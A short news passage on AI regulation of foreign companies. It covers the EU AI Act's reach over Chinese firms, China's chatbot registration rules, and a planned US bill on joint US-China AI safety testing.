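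Foreign companies face some rules too. The EU's AI Act covers Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but it can do little about those that don't. China has required companies to register public chatbots with its regulator since 2023, though its checks focus heavily on political content. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests and ways to verify the results, which any rule binding both countries would need.
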